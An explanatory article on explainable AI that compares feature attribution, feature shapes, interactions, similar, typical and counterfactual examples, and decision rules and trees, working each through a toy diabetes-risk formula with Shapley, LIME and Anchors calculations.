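# Feature-based, example-based and rule-based explanations of AI decisions, and how people combine them

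## What are feature-based, example-based and rule-based explanations?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to present the decisions of AI systems in terms people can understand. Much of it concerns predictive models, which are programs that take a description of a case and estimate something unknown about it. The estimate, called the prediction, may be a category, such as the species of a bird in a photograph, or a number, such as the sale price of a house. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, determines the steps that lead to a prediction. It adjusts the model until its outputs fit the training data, a large set of past cases with known outcomes.

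A case is described by its features. A feature is a piece of information about the input that a person can interpret, such as the size, location or age of a house, a patient's blood sugar level, or the shape of a bird's beak. Models often work on rawer data. A photograph, for example, enters the model as a grid of pixel values. A single pixel means nothing to a birdwatcher, so a useful explanation has to group pixels into meaningful parts.

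Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough for anyone to follow directly. Neural networks are much harder to follow because a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, as Molnar (2025) notes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*. People who must act on a prediction or live with its consequences usually care how the model reached it, though someone who only wants a bird's name may not. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) gives the example of a refused loan. An applicant who learns how the refusal came about can judge whether it was based on valid criteria, or on skin colour or a proxy for it.

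People also want explanations for different reasons, even from the same model. In *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) call these reasons explanation goals. In their example, a house seller may want to know how to raise the predicted price, while an estate agent may want to know why the prediction differs from her own estimate. Other goals on their list include detecting bias, learning from the AI and telling similar cases apart.

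### The form of an explanation

Jin and colleagues reviewed the research literature and noticed that many XAI algorithms produce only a few recurring kinds of output. In *Invisible Users*, a later account of the work, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) call each kind an explanation form. An explanation form is the structure in which an explanation relates features to a prediction, whatever algorithm produced the explanation and whatever it contains in a given case.

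An explanation that lists each feature with a number for its contribution keeps the same form even when the algorithm, the content or the display changes. Two well-known algorithms, LIME and SHAP, compute the numbers differently and may well arrive at different ones, but both produce this kind of list. Blood sugar may head the list for one patient and age for the next. A designer might draw the numbers as a bar chart for a patient's records and as a colour overlay for a photograph.

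This separation makes it possible to ask ordinary people what they want. Most patients could say whether they would rather see a list of contributions or the record of a comparable patient, even though few could choose between LIME and SHAP. Jin and colleagues put choices of this kind to 32 laypeople. The researchers included only forms that require no technical knowledge, which ruled out, for example, pictures of what an artificial neuron responds to. They also looked for forms whose information does not overlap, so that a designer could combine several without repetition.

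Jin and colleagues compare the features in an explanation to the words in a sentence, since the same ones can be put together in quite different ways. Feature-based explanations quantify how features relate to the outcome. Example-based explanations show features together in whole cases. Rule-based explanations connect features to outcomes through logical conditions. The table lists the eight forms of explanation they distinguish, illustrated with a model that predicts diabetes. The numbers are only illustrative.

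| Family | Form | What the reader gets | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Feature attribution | A number for each feature: its contribution to one prediction | Blood sugar adds 30 points to this patient's predicted risk, body weight adds 12, age takes off 5. |
| Feature-based | Feature shape | A curve or set of values: how the average prediction varies with one feature | Predicted risk stays flat at low blood sugar levels, then climbs steeply. |
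| Feature-based | Feature interaction | The joint effect of two or more features | High blood sugar and high body weight together raise the risk by more than their separate effects added up. |
| Example-based | Similar example | A case with features close to those of the input, whatever its prediction | Another patient of about the same age, weight and blood sugar, with the model's prediction for her. |
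| Example-based | Typical example (prototype) | A case that represents a predicted class well | A patient with the high blood sugar and abnormal long-term blood sugar reading characteristic of diabetes. |
| Example-based | Counterfactual example | A case that differs from the input as little as possible but receives a different prediction | A patient with the same values except for lower blood sugar, whom the model predicts to be healthy. |
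| Rule-based | Decision rule | An if-then statement whose conditions lead to a prediction | If blood sugar is high and the person is overweight, then the risk is above 80%. |
| Rule-based | Decision tree | A branching diagram of conditions that ends in predictions | Is blood sugar high? If so, is the person overweight? If so, high risk. |

The three kinds of example are easy to confuse because each is a case shown with its prediction, but they differ in how the algorithm picks the case. A similar example is the case whose features are closest to the input's, whether or not it has the same prediction. A counterfactual example is the closest case with a different prediction. A typical example need not resemble the input. For instance, a slim 35-year-old patient predicted to have diabetes might be shown a heavy 70-year-old man as the typical diabetic.

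The forms on the list overlap more than its selection criteria suggest. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a decision rule and a decision tree carry much the same information. They keep both because different algorithms usually generate them and because text and diagrams look different to users. These reasons make sense for a designer, but the idea of a form was meant to set aside differences in algorithm and appearance. They also describe feature interaction as an extension of feature shape to more than one feature.

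Four kinds of context accompany the eight forms: the input, the output, the model's performance (how accurate it is overall) and the dataset (which cases it learned from). The 2021 account also describes certainty, the model's confidence in a particular prediction. This context doesn't explain a prediction by itself, but it affects how much weight to give an explanation. A patient should read "blood sugar adds 30 points" differently if the model is wrong in one case out of three, or if it learned from hardly anyone under 40.

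### Local and global explanations

A local explanation concerns one prediction, as in "blood sugar contributed most to this patient's score". A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, which in practice often means its average behaviour over a dataset, as in "blood sugar is the most important feature across all patients". The two can differ, because a feature such as age may have little effect on average across ten thousand patients but still change the prediction for one of them.

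Some forms of explanation are clearly local or global. A counterfactual example is local because it starts from a particular input, while a feature shape is global. Feature attribution is local when it explains one case and global when the contributions are averaged over many. Rules are harder to classify. Jin and colleagues class them as global, yet the algorithms they list for producing rules include Anchors, which Molnar counts among the local methods. Anchors takes one case and looks for a few conditions under which the prediction is very likely to stay the same, whatever values the other features take. A loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), used Anchors for its rule-based explanations and reports that the algorithm also returns a rule's precision and coverage. Precision is how reliably the prediction holds when the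 conditions are met, and coverage is the share of cases that meet them. A rule that covers few cases can look the same as one that describes the whole model.

The same decision tree can explain both the model as a whole and a single decision. Speith notes that a very large tree may be incomprehensible as a whole, but a reader can still trace the path of a single case through it. An explanation can also cover a subgroup of patients, such as women over 60, by averaging over that group.

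### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, if an engineer trains a text generator on explanations that people wrote and uses it to comment on another model's predictions, the comments will probably read well but may have no connection to how that model made them.

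In their example of the danger, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model actually reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, presumably worse than an obviously bad one, which the judge would at least distrust.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation seems good, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Researchers instead test the explanation against the model. They can delete the features that an attribution ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. A set of rules can make its own predictions, so researchers can count how often these match the model's. Neither test is conclusive, and Jacovi and Goldberg think complete faithfulness is unattainable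 because any explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would rather treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to explain its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions as a result, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer.

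Plausibility has nonetheless remained a popular criterion for evaluating explanations. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new XAI methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common criterion. These evaluations often measure the overlap between the features an explanation highlights and the features a person marked as important. But a model can be wrong and still come with a plausible explanation, and this will happen more often as algorithms get better at producing plausible explanations. For example, if a bird classifier relies on the branch instead of the beak, an explanation that accurately highlights the branch will score badly on plausibility, but it would help a student revising for a biology exam much more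 than one that highlights the beak.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh therefore want plausibility to reflect the quality of the prediction, so that explanations look convincing when the model is right and odd when it is wrong. The imaginary punctuation system does this. Their proposal only makes sense if explanations are faithful, and they assume a satisfactory level of faithfulness from the start.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines utility as whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, and treats it as separate from the other two properties. A person may find an explanation convincing, and even prefer it, without making better decisions with it.

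### Other ways to divide the field

The borders between features, examples and rules are conventions, and counterfactuals show this best because the same one can take all three forms. "Lower your blood sugar by this much and the prediction changes" is a feature change. A patient record identical to yours except for the blood sugar reading is an example. "If blood sugar is below this level and all else stays the same, then healthy" is a rule. Jin and colleagues recognize this overlap and treat counterfactuals as examples, because a changed feature or a rule makes sense only with the other features held constant, and a whole case shows those features. In an earlier edition of his textbook, Molnar put counterfactual explanations among the example-based methods because a counterfactual is a new instance, but acknowledged that they could also fit elsewhere. The 2025 edition lists them under local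 methods, and places counterfactuals and anchors "somewhere in the middle" between methods that attribute a prediction to all features and methods that vary one feature at a time.

Other papers classify explanations differently, and the same method can fall into different categories from one paper to the next. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts Anchors, which outputs rules, as an example-based method, and so does *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes counterfactuals a separate type and adds a fifth, explanations by concepts. For language models, Sun works with highlighted input text, free-text explanations and step-by-step reasoning. The highlights amount to feature attribution over words, but the other two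 don't belong to any one category in the table above, since prose can contain a comparison, a rule or both. Speith compared eleven papers that classify explanation methods and found that some sort methods by how they extract information from a model, some by what the methods produce, some along independent dimensions such as local and global, and some by a mixture of these.

A more radical alternative starts from the user's question. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) presents a machine-readable catalogue of nine explanation types, each with a question it answers. A case-based explanation answers "To what other situations has this recommendation been applied?", which is close to giving a similar example. A contrastive explanation answers why the system chose one option over another. But a scientific explanation cites the studies behind a recommendation, and probing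 a diabetes model cannot reveal those. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) extends the catalogue to fifteen types, including one that identifies whom to contact for a human review.

Chari and colleagues studied what clinicians needed from a diabetes support system, starting from a panel of three specialists. More than half of the need was for everyday explanations, which draw on general understanding and clinical experience, and contextual explanations, which bring in circumstances beyond the model's inputs. Neither is among Jin and colleagues' eight forms. The panel was tiny, but the omission follows from where Jin and colleagues started. They began with what algorithms can produce, and algorithms of this kind produce facts about the model.

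The choice of categories also affects how many studies are counted under each type of explanation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found feature importance in 58 studies, example-based explanations in 14, rule-based ones in 10 and counterfactuals in 8. If counterfactuals count as examples, as they do for Jin and colleagues, the example-based total is between 14 and 22, depending on how many studies used both. Feature-based explanations are the most common under either classification.

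## What does each form say about the same prediction?

A model small enough to write on one line makes the forms easy to compare, because anyone can check an explanation against the formula. Suppose a clinic predicts diabetes risk from three yes/no features: high blood sugar (G), overweight (W) and inactive (I). Each equals 1 if it applies to the patient and 0 if it doesn't. The model is:

Risk in per cent = 10 + 40G + 10W + 10I + 20GW

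The last term adds 20 points only for patients who have high blood sugar and are also overweight. A score of 70 or more counts as high risk. The numbers have no medical basis.

One patient has high blood sugar and is overweight, but she exercises regularly, so her profile (G, W, I) is (1,1,0). Her score is 10 + 40 + 10 + 20 = 80. Three yes/no features allow eight profiles, all equally common at this clinic.

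| High blood sugar | Overweight | Inactive | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Not high |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | Not high |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | Not high |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | Not high |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | Not high |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | Not high |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | High (the patient) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | High |

The average score is 45. Real models rarely have a formula this readable, but most of the algorithms below don't need one. They feed profiles into the model and work from the resulting scores.

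### Feature attribution

The patient scores 35 points above average, and a feature attribution divides those 35 points among her three features. But a feature's contribution depends on what else is known. Someone who knew nothing about her would guess the average, 45. Learning that her blood sugar is high would narrow the eight profiles to four, whose average is 70, so that fact would contribute 25 points. If they already knew that she was overweight, the same fact would raise their guess from 55 to 85 and contribute 30 points.

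The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of this kind in 1953, when he worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. His method gives each player the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the players could join. With three features as the players, there are six orders.

| Order of arrival | High blood sugar | Overweight | Not inactive |
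|---|---|---|---|
| G, W, I | +25 | +15 | −5 |
| G, I, W | +25 | +15 | −5 |
| W, G, I | +30 | +10 | −5 |
| W, I, G | +30 | +10 | −5 |
| I, G, W | +25 | +15 | −5 |
| I, W, G | +30 | +10 | −5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +27.5 | +12.5 | −5 |

The usual formula groups together the orders that give the same result:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i and d is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features without i, and |S| is the size of S. The value v(S) is the average score of all profiles that match the patient on the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For blood sugar, S can be empty, W alone, I alone, or both, which gives ⅓ × 25 + ⅙ × 30 + ⅙ × 25 + ⅓ × 30 = 27.5.

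The three values sum to 35, as they should. Inactivity has a negative value because the patient is active, while half of the clinic's patients are inactive.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained single predictions in this way before Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is now one of the two most widely used attribution methods. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that consist of one number per feature plus a starting value, only Shapley values have three properties at once. The numbers add up to the prediction. A feature missing from the input gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number cannot go down. The proof takes v as given, but there are several reasonable ways to define v.

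### Feature shape and interaction

The standard way to compute a feature shape is partial dependence. To get it for blood sugar, an analyst takes all eight profiles, sets G to 0 in each and averages the scores, then sets G to 1 and averages again. The results are 20 and 70. With N cases in the data, the formula is:

PD(g) = (1/N) Σ f(g, other features of case i)

A feature with many possible values, such as age, gives a curve instead of two points. The difference between 70 and the overall average of 45 is the 25 points that blood sugar contributes when the Shapley calculation adds it first, so both forms use this difference.

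The feature shape shows that high blood sugar raises risk by 50 points on average, but the increase is 40 points for people who aren't overweight and 60 for people who are. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a line for every case as well as the average. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature for half of the cases and falls just as steeply for the other half, so the average line, called the partial dependence curve, is almost flat even though the feature matters. They found a milder version in real data on house prices around Boston. The average curve for the age of homes was largely flat, but predicted prices tended to rise with age in districts where homes have more rooms and to fall in the others.

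Correlated features cause a different problem. If an analyst sets weight to 40 kilograms in every record, some records will describe two-metre adults weighing 40 kilograms, unlike anyone in the model's training data. Apley (2016) proposed accumulated local effects to address this in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. For each narrow range of a feature, the method takes only the cases within that range, measures how the prediction changes from one end of the range to the other, and adds up these changes to form a curve. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, notes that clinical features are often far from independent and recommends drawing separate curves for different values of a second feature.

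Doing that for the toy model reveals the interaction. These are the average scores for each combination of blood sugar and weight:

| | Not overweight | Overweight |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood sugar | 15 | 25 |
| High blood sugar | 55 | 85 |

Being overweight adds 10 points at normal blood sugar and 30 at high blood sugar. The difference, 20, is the interaction.

The patient could not tell this from her attribution. The term 20GW is worth 20 points for her and 5 points for the average patient, and the Shapley calculation splits the 15-point difference evenly between blood sugar and weight. A model with no interaction, Risk = 55G + 25W + 10I, would give her the same score, the same average score for comparison, and the same three attributions. But if she lost the excess weight, her score would fall to 55 under that model and to 50 under the clinic's.

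In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) measured how often this matters. His method compares a feature's effect by itself with its effect alongside the patient's other features. High blood sugar adds 25 points alone and 30 in context, so Oh would label it "amplified". The patient's exercise subtracts 5 points either way, so it is "standalone". Other labels cover features that the rest of the profile makes redundant, switches off or reverses. Oh applied the labels to models trained on four real datasets. Among pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values, 45% to 57% had different labels. He counted only features with a noticeable effect and a stable label, about a quarter of the total, so the result is weak evidence about the many features that hardly matter.

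Even a number for the interaction can be ambiguous. Oh compares a model that gives 1 if either of two conditions holds with a model that gives 1 only if both hold. The interaction value is −0.25 for a person who meets both conditions under the first model, and also for a person who meets only one under the second. But the first person would still get a 1 if they met only one condition, while the second person's one condition has no effect without the other.

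### How SHAP and LIME estimate the numbers

An exact Shapley calculation needs v for every set of features. Three features have 8 sets, and 30 features have more than a billion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, so it isn't obvious how to find v for a real model.

SHAP fills in the missing features with values from other cases, known as the background data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To find v for payment history alone, SHAP keeps her payment history, takes savings and loan size from a background applicant, and runs the model on the combined values. It repeats this for the other background applicants and averages the results.

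Kernel SHAP, the version that works for any model, also saves time by trying only a sample of the sets. It then fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are in S, and the coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. For this to work, each set needs a particular weight in the regression:

weight(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the explanation to start at the average and end at the prediction. In the toy model, each of the other six sets has a weight of ⅓, and the regression returns exactly 27.5, 12.5 and −5. For models built from decision trees, a faster algorithm, TreeSHAP, calculates Shapley values exactly by working through the branches.

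Because Kernel SHAP relies on samples, a second run can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. Hwang and colleagues ran it five times per person, with 100 background cases each time. For one neural network trained on a large consumer credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs. The attributions changed little even where the ranking changed, which suggests that several features were nearly tied, but an applicant who reads only the top feature would still get a different reason for her refusal when the ranking changed there.

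LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is slightly older. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start with the case they want to explain, change some of its features at random and run the model on each altered version. Then they fit a linear formula g to the results, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

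Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

where f(z) is the model's score for an altered version z, and the weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original. The coefficients of g are the attributions. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a limited number of features, ten for example.

Suppose the eight profiles serve as the altered versions, and each profile's weight halves with every feature that differs from the patient's. LIME then gives about +53 for high blood sugar, +23 for being overweight and −10 for not being inactive. The first two numbers would be 50 and 20 if all profiles counted equally, and would approach 60 and 30 if only the closest profiles counted. So the result depends on how quickly the weight falls off, which someone has to choose.

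These numbers are about twice the Shapley values, mainly because a LIME coefficient compares having a feature with not having it, while a Shapley value compares the patient with the average, and half of the clinic's patients already have high blood sugar.

LIME's formula also gives the patient a score of 77.8 instead of 80. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, so its explanations need not add up to the prediction. They showed that replacing these weights with the ones above turns LIME's regression into Kernel SHAP.

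LIME removes words from a text or greys out patches of similar pixels in a photograph, so its explanations can contain only those words or patches. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No list of patches can explain that label, because no patch is responsible for it. But LIME can expose a bad model. One of their text classifiers separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that in one case it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

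### What the baseline changes

An attribution always explains how a prediction differs from the prediction for a baseline, which can be a single case or a group. So far the baseline has been the clinic's average patient. Changing the baseline changes the attribution, even for the same woman and the same model.

| Baseline | Its score | High blood sugar | Overweight | Not inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
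| Average of all eight profiles | 45 | +27.5 | +12.5 | −5 |
| Someone with none of the three risk factors | 10 | +50 | +20 | 0 |
| Someone who is overweight and has no other risk factor | 20 | +60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of patients with high blood sugar | 70 | 0 | +15 | −5 |

All four rows are correct. A specialist who sees only patients with high blood sugar would learn nothing from being told about it, so the last row might suit her best. But a reader who doesn't know the baseline could take the zero in that row to mean that blood sugar has no influence.

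*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) says a single baseline case is perhaps the easiest to understand but does not settle where to place it. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and want researchers to report the baseline along with the numbers.

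Correlated features complicate the choice further. Suppose that at another clinic, the overweight patients are exactly those with high blood sugar. Only four profiles occur there, with an average score of 50, so the patient's attributions have to sum to 30. One option is the marginal approach, Kernel SHAP's default, which fills in missing features independently. It gives +25 for blood sugar, +10 for weight and −5 for not being inactive. This requires running the model on people with high blood sugar who aren't overweight, even though the clinic has no such patients.

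The conditional approach instead averages only over patients who really occur. Since blood sugar and weight always go together, learning one reveals the other, and each gets +17.5. But the attribution no longer reflects how heavily the model relies on each feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an extreme example, in which a feature the model never uses gets as much credit as the feature it is correlated with.

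The marginal version suits an engineer who wants to know what the model does with its inputs, and the conditional version suits someone who wants to know what each fact reveals about the prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning because the versions give such different results. This seems right as a criticism of how people cite the proof, but the proof still holds for anyone who has settled on a definition of v.

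### Similar, typical and counterfactual examples

Jin and colleagues define all three kinds of example as the solutions to small optimisation problems. Two of them need a measure of distance. The simplest one for yes/no features counts how many of them differ:

d(x, x′) = |G − G′| + |W − W′| + |I − I′|

To find a similar example, the algorithm minimises the distance to the patient x:

similar example = argmin d(x′, x)

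where "argmin" means the x′ that makes the expression as small as possible. Three profiles are one step away from (1,1,0). They are (1,1,1) with a score of 90, (1,0,0) with 50 and (0,1,0) with 20. A system that displays only one neighbour has to break the tie somehow, and the patient will get a very different impression from a neighbour at 90 than from one at 20. The k-nearest-neighbours method shows several at once, where k is the number of cases.

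For typical examples, Jin and colleagues choose the case with the highest probability of belonging to the class:

typical example = argmax p( f(x′) = high risk )

If the score stands in for that probability, the typical high-risk patient is (1,1,1), with a score of 90. Unlike the patient whose prediction is being explained, she is inactive, and she is the most extreme case available. The case with the highest probability may not be the most representative. For example, a bird classifier may assign its highest probability to a perfectly lit photograph of a kind that few birdwatchers take.

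Other methods look for cases in the middle of the class. K-medoids picks a fixed number of real cases that minimize the total distance from every case to its nearest pick. The toy model has only two high-risk profiles, one step apart, so by this standard the patient is as typical as the inactive woman. MMD-critic selects a group of prototypes whose spread of features matches that of the whole dataset, then adds "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Some neural networks learn prototypes during training and classify new images by comparing them with these.

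The choice of distance measure often decides which case is nearest. Suppose a patient has a blood sugar of 150 milligrams per decilitre and a body mass index (BMI) of 31. Candidate A has 155 and 40, and candidate B has 165 and 31. With ordinary straight-line distance, A is closer, at about 10 against 15. Converting blood sugar to millimoles per litre, the unit used in many countries, divides the differences in blood sugar by 18, to about 0.3 and 0.8. B is then much closer, at about 0.8 against 9. Analysts usually rescale features to a common range to avoid this, though such rescaling assumes that the features matter equally for similarity.

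Photographs need a different distance measure because two pictures of the same bird can differ in almost every pixel. Systems usually compare the internal descriptions that the neural network computes for each picture. The neighbours are then pictures with similar descriptions, which may not look alike to a birdwatcher.

The search for a counterfactual example adds one condition to this, a different prediction:

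counterfactual example = argmin d(x′, x), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where f is now the predicted class. Changing only the patient's weight gives 50, and changing only her blood sugar gives 20. Both scores are below 70 and both profiles are one step away, so either is a valid counterfactual. They are also two of her three nearest neighbours. The algorithm has no reason to prefer one, but the patient might, since losing weight and lowering blood sugar require different things of her.

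*Transcending XAI Algorithm Boundaries through End-User-Inspired Design* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) proposes letting users decide. The search keeps the two basic requirements, a different prediction and a limited distance, and adds a list of features that must stay the same, a list of features that must change, and a permitted range for each change. Among the cases that remain, it picks those with the fewest changes. If the patient marks blood sugar as fixed, the only single change that works is to lose weight. The list of mandatory changes needs some care. If she puts activity on it because she is willing to exercise more, the search has to change I from 0 to 1 and will advise her to stop exercising while she loses weight. If activity were measured more finely than yes or no, a sensible range would prevent this.

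The counterfactuals also depend on the cut-off. If the clinic counted 50 or more as high risk, losing weight would no longer be enough, and the change in blood sugar would be the only one-step counterfactual. The attribution would stay the same because it explains the score without using the cut-off.

### Decision rules and trees

A rule covers every profile that meets its conditions. For the patient, a natural candidate is "IF high blood sugar AND overweight THEN high risk". The table compares its precision (how often the prediction holds when the conditions are met) and coverage (how many profiles meet them) with those of other rules.

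| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% |
| High blood sugar | 50% | 50% |
| Overweight | 50% | 50% |
| Not inactive | 25% | 50% |
| High blood sugar and overweight | 100% | 25% |
| High blood sugar, overweight and not inactive | 100% | 12.5% |

The last rule is as reliable as the one above it but applies to half as many people. The rule can omit exercise because exercise never moves anyone across the 70-point line, even though her exercise has an attribution of −5.

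Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) automated the search for such rules in *Anchors*. The user sets a minimum precision (95% by default), and Anchors should return the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach it. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes the search step by step. The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each of the patient's feature values in turn. If no candidate is precise enough, it keeps the most precise one and tries adding another value. In the toy model, high blood sugar and overweight tie at 50% precision in the first round. Whichever one the search keeps, it adds the other in the second round, reaches 100% and stops.

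A real model has too many possible inputs to check, so Anchors estimates precision from samples. It holds the features in the rule fixed, varies the others and counts how often the prediction stays the same. A statistical procedure, KL-LUCB, assigns more samples to the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart. Because precision is only estimated, the final rule meets the precision target with high probability rather than certainty. Coverage can also take a lot of computation. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), which analyses Anchors for text, reports that the default implementation looks for the shortest rule instead, since shorter rules tend to cover more inputs.

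This sampling is slow, and Yu and colleagues write that explaining one input can take several hours in some settings. To save time, they store half-finished rules and adapt them to similar inputs later, which made explanations of the language model Llama 3 almost nine times as fast.

Because of the sampling, the percentages describe altered versions of one case, which may not resemble the people who come to the clinic. On text, Anchors replaces words with a placeholder, which produces sentences that nobody would write. Coverage can also be modest. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) shows an anchor with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22 for a patient in a set of health records whom the model predicted would die. A reader would know what to expect when the rule applies, but the rule gives no information about the other 78% of cases.

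A rule list covers those cases too. It is a series of rules in a fixed order, and the first one that fits decides. For the clinic's model, a complete list needs only two lines:

- IF high blood sugar AND overweight THEN high risk
- ELSE not high risk

Jin and colleagues also mention falling rule lists, which put the highest-risk group first so that doctors can quickly see whom to examine. Using average scores instead of classes, such a list would give 85 for overweight patients with high blood sugar, 55 for other patients with high blood sugar, and 20 for everyone else. Algorithms for learning rule lists typically collect many frequent conditions and then search for a short ordered list of them that fits the data. Bayesian rule lists, for instance, score each candidate list by how well it predicts the outcomes and how short it is.

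A decision tree reaches the same predictions through a series of questions. The usual algorithm chooses them one at a time, each time picking the question that leaves the most uniform groups. The scores in the toy model have a variance of 775, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Splitting the patients by blood sugar reduces the average variance within the two groups to 150, compared with 675 for weight and 750 for activity, so the first question is about blood sugar. Among patients with high blood sugar, the best next question is about weight, and these two questions are enough to predict high risk. To reproduce every score, the tree would need a separate branch for each profile.

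A tree or rule list that explains another model is trained on that model's predictions instead of the true outcomes. The toy model is simple enough for a tree to copy perfectly, but a neural network usually isn't. An engineer must then choose between a small tree whose predictions often differ from the network's and a large one that few people would read.

The table below gives the result of each of the eight forms for the patient with a score of 80, and the most important facts about the model that she could not learn from that form.

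| Form | What the patient learns | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Compared with the average of 45, blood sugar adds 27.5 points, weight adds 12.5 and not being inactive takes off 5 | That blood sugar and weight reinforce each other, and which changes would bring her below 70 |
| Feature shape | Average risk is 20 with normal blood sugar and 70 with high blood sugar | That her own risk would fall by 60 points, not 50, if her blood sugar were normal |
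| Feature interaction | Being overweight adds 10 points at normal blood sugar and 30 at high blood sugar | The effect of her exercise |
| Similar example | Patients who differ from her in one feature score 90, 50 and 20 | How the model combines the features, and what happens when two of them change |
| Typical example | A typical high-risk patient has high blood sugar, is overweight and is inactive | That inactivity isn't needed for a high-risk prediction |
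| Counterfactual example | Her score would be 50 if she weren't overweight and 20 if her blood sugar were normal | Whether she can make either change, and the effect of her exercise |
| Decision rule | Everyone with high blood sugar who is overweight gets a high-risk prediction | How far above 70 she is, and what the model predicts for people outside the rule |
| Decision tree | The questions that lead to her prediction and to everyone else's | Differences in score within a branch, such as 80 and 90 |

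## Which steps of reasoning does each form leave to the reader?

To get from an explanation to the prediction, a reader usually has to add some reasoning of her own. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, illustrate this with a model that grades brain tumours as high or low. A heatmap colours the parts of the scan that mattered most to the prediction. Written out as a chain, the explanation is very short:

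> Highlighted regions → high-grade tumour

A doctor needs more than this to follow it. Here are the steps she has to add, in square brackets:

> Highlighted regions → [the regions show tumour enhancement] → [tumour enhancement indicates a high grade] → high-grade tumour

Enhancement is the brightening of tissue on a scan after an injection of contrast dye. A neurosurgeon who sees the heatmap's colour over a bright patch adds both steps automatically. But if the heatmap highlights tissue outside the tumour, she doesn't have the knowledge to supply the missing steps. The model may have found a real link between that tissue and the tumour's grade, but she couldn't follow the explanation because medicine hasn't discovered the link yet.

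In an earlier study by the same group, neurosurgeons preferred heatmaps that missed some important regions to heatmaps that highlighted unexpected ones, which confused them. Even with reasonable heatmaps, some doctors asked why the AI had highlighted these regions and not others that looked just as relevant.

Jin and colleagues blame the form of the explanation for this, not its content. A heatmap marks a place on the scan without describing what is there. They compare the AI to an alien who must learn human language, including the grammar that makes a sentence complete, but may choose different words than a human would.

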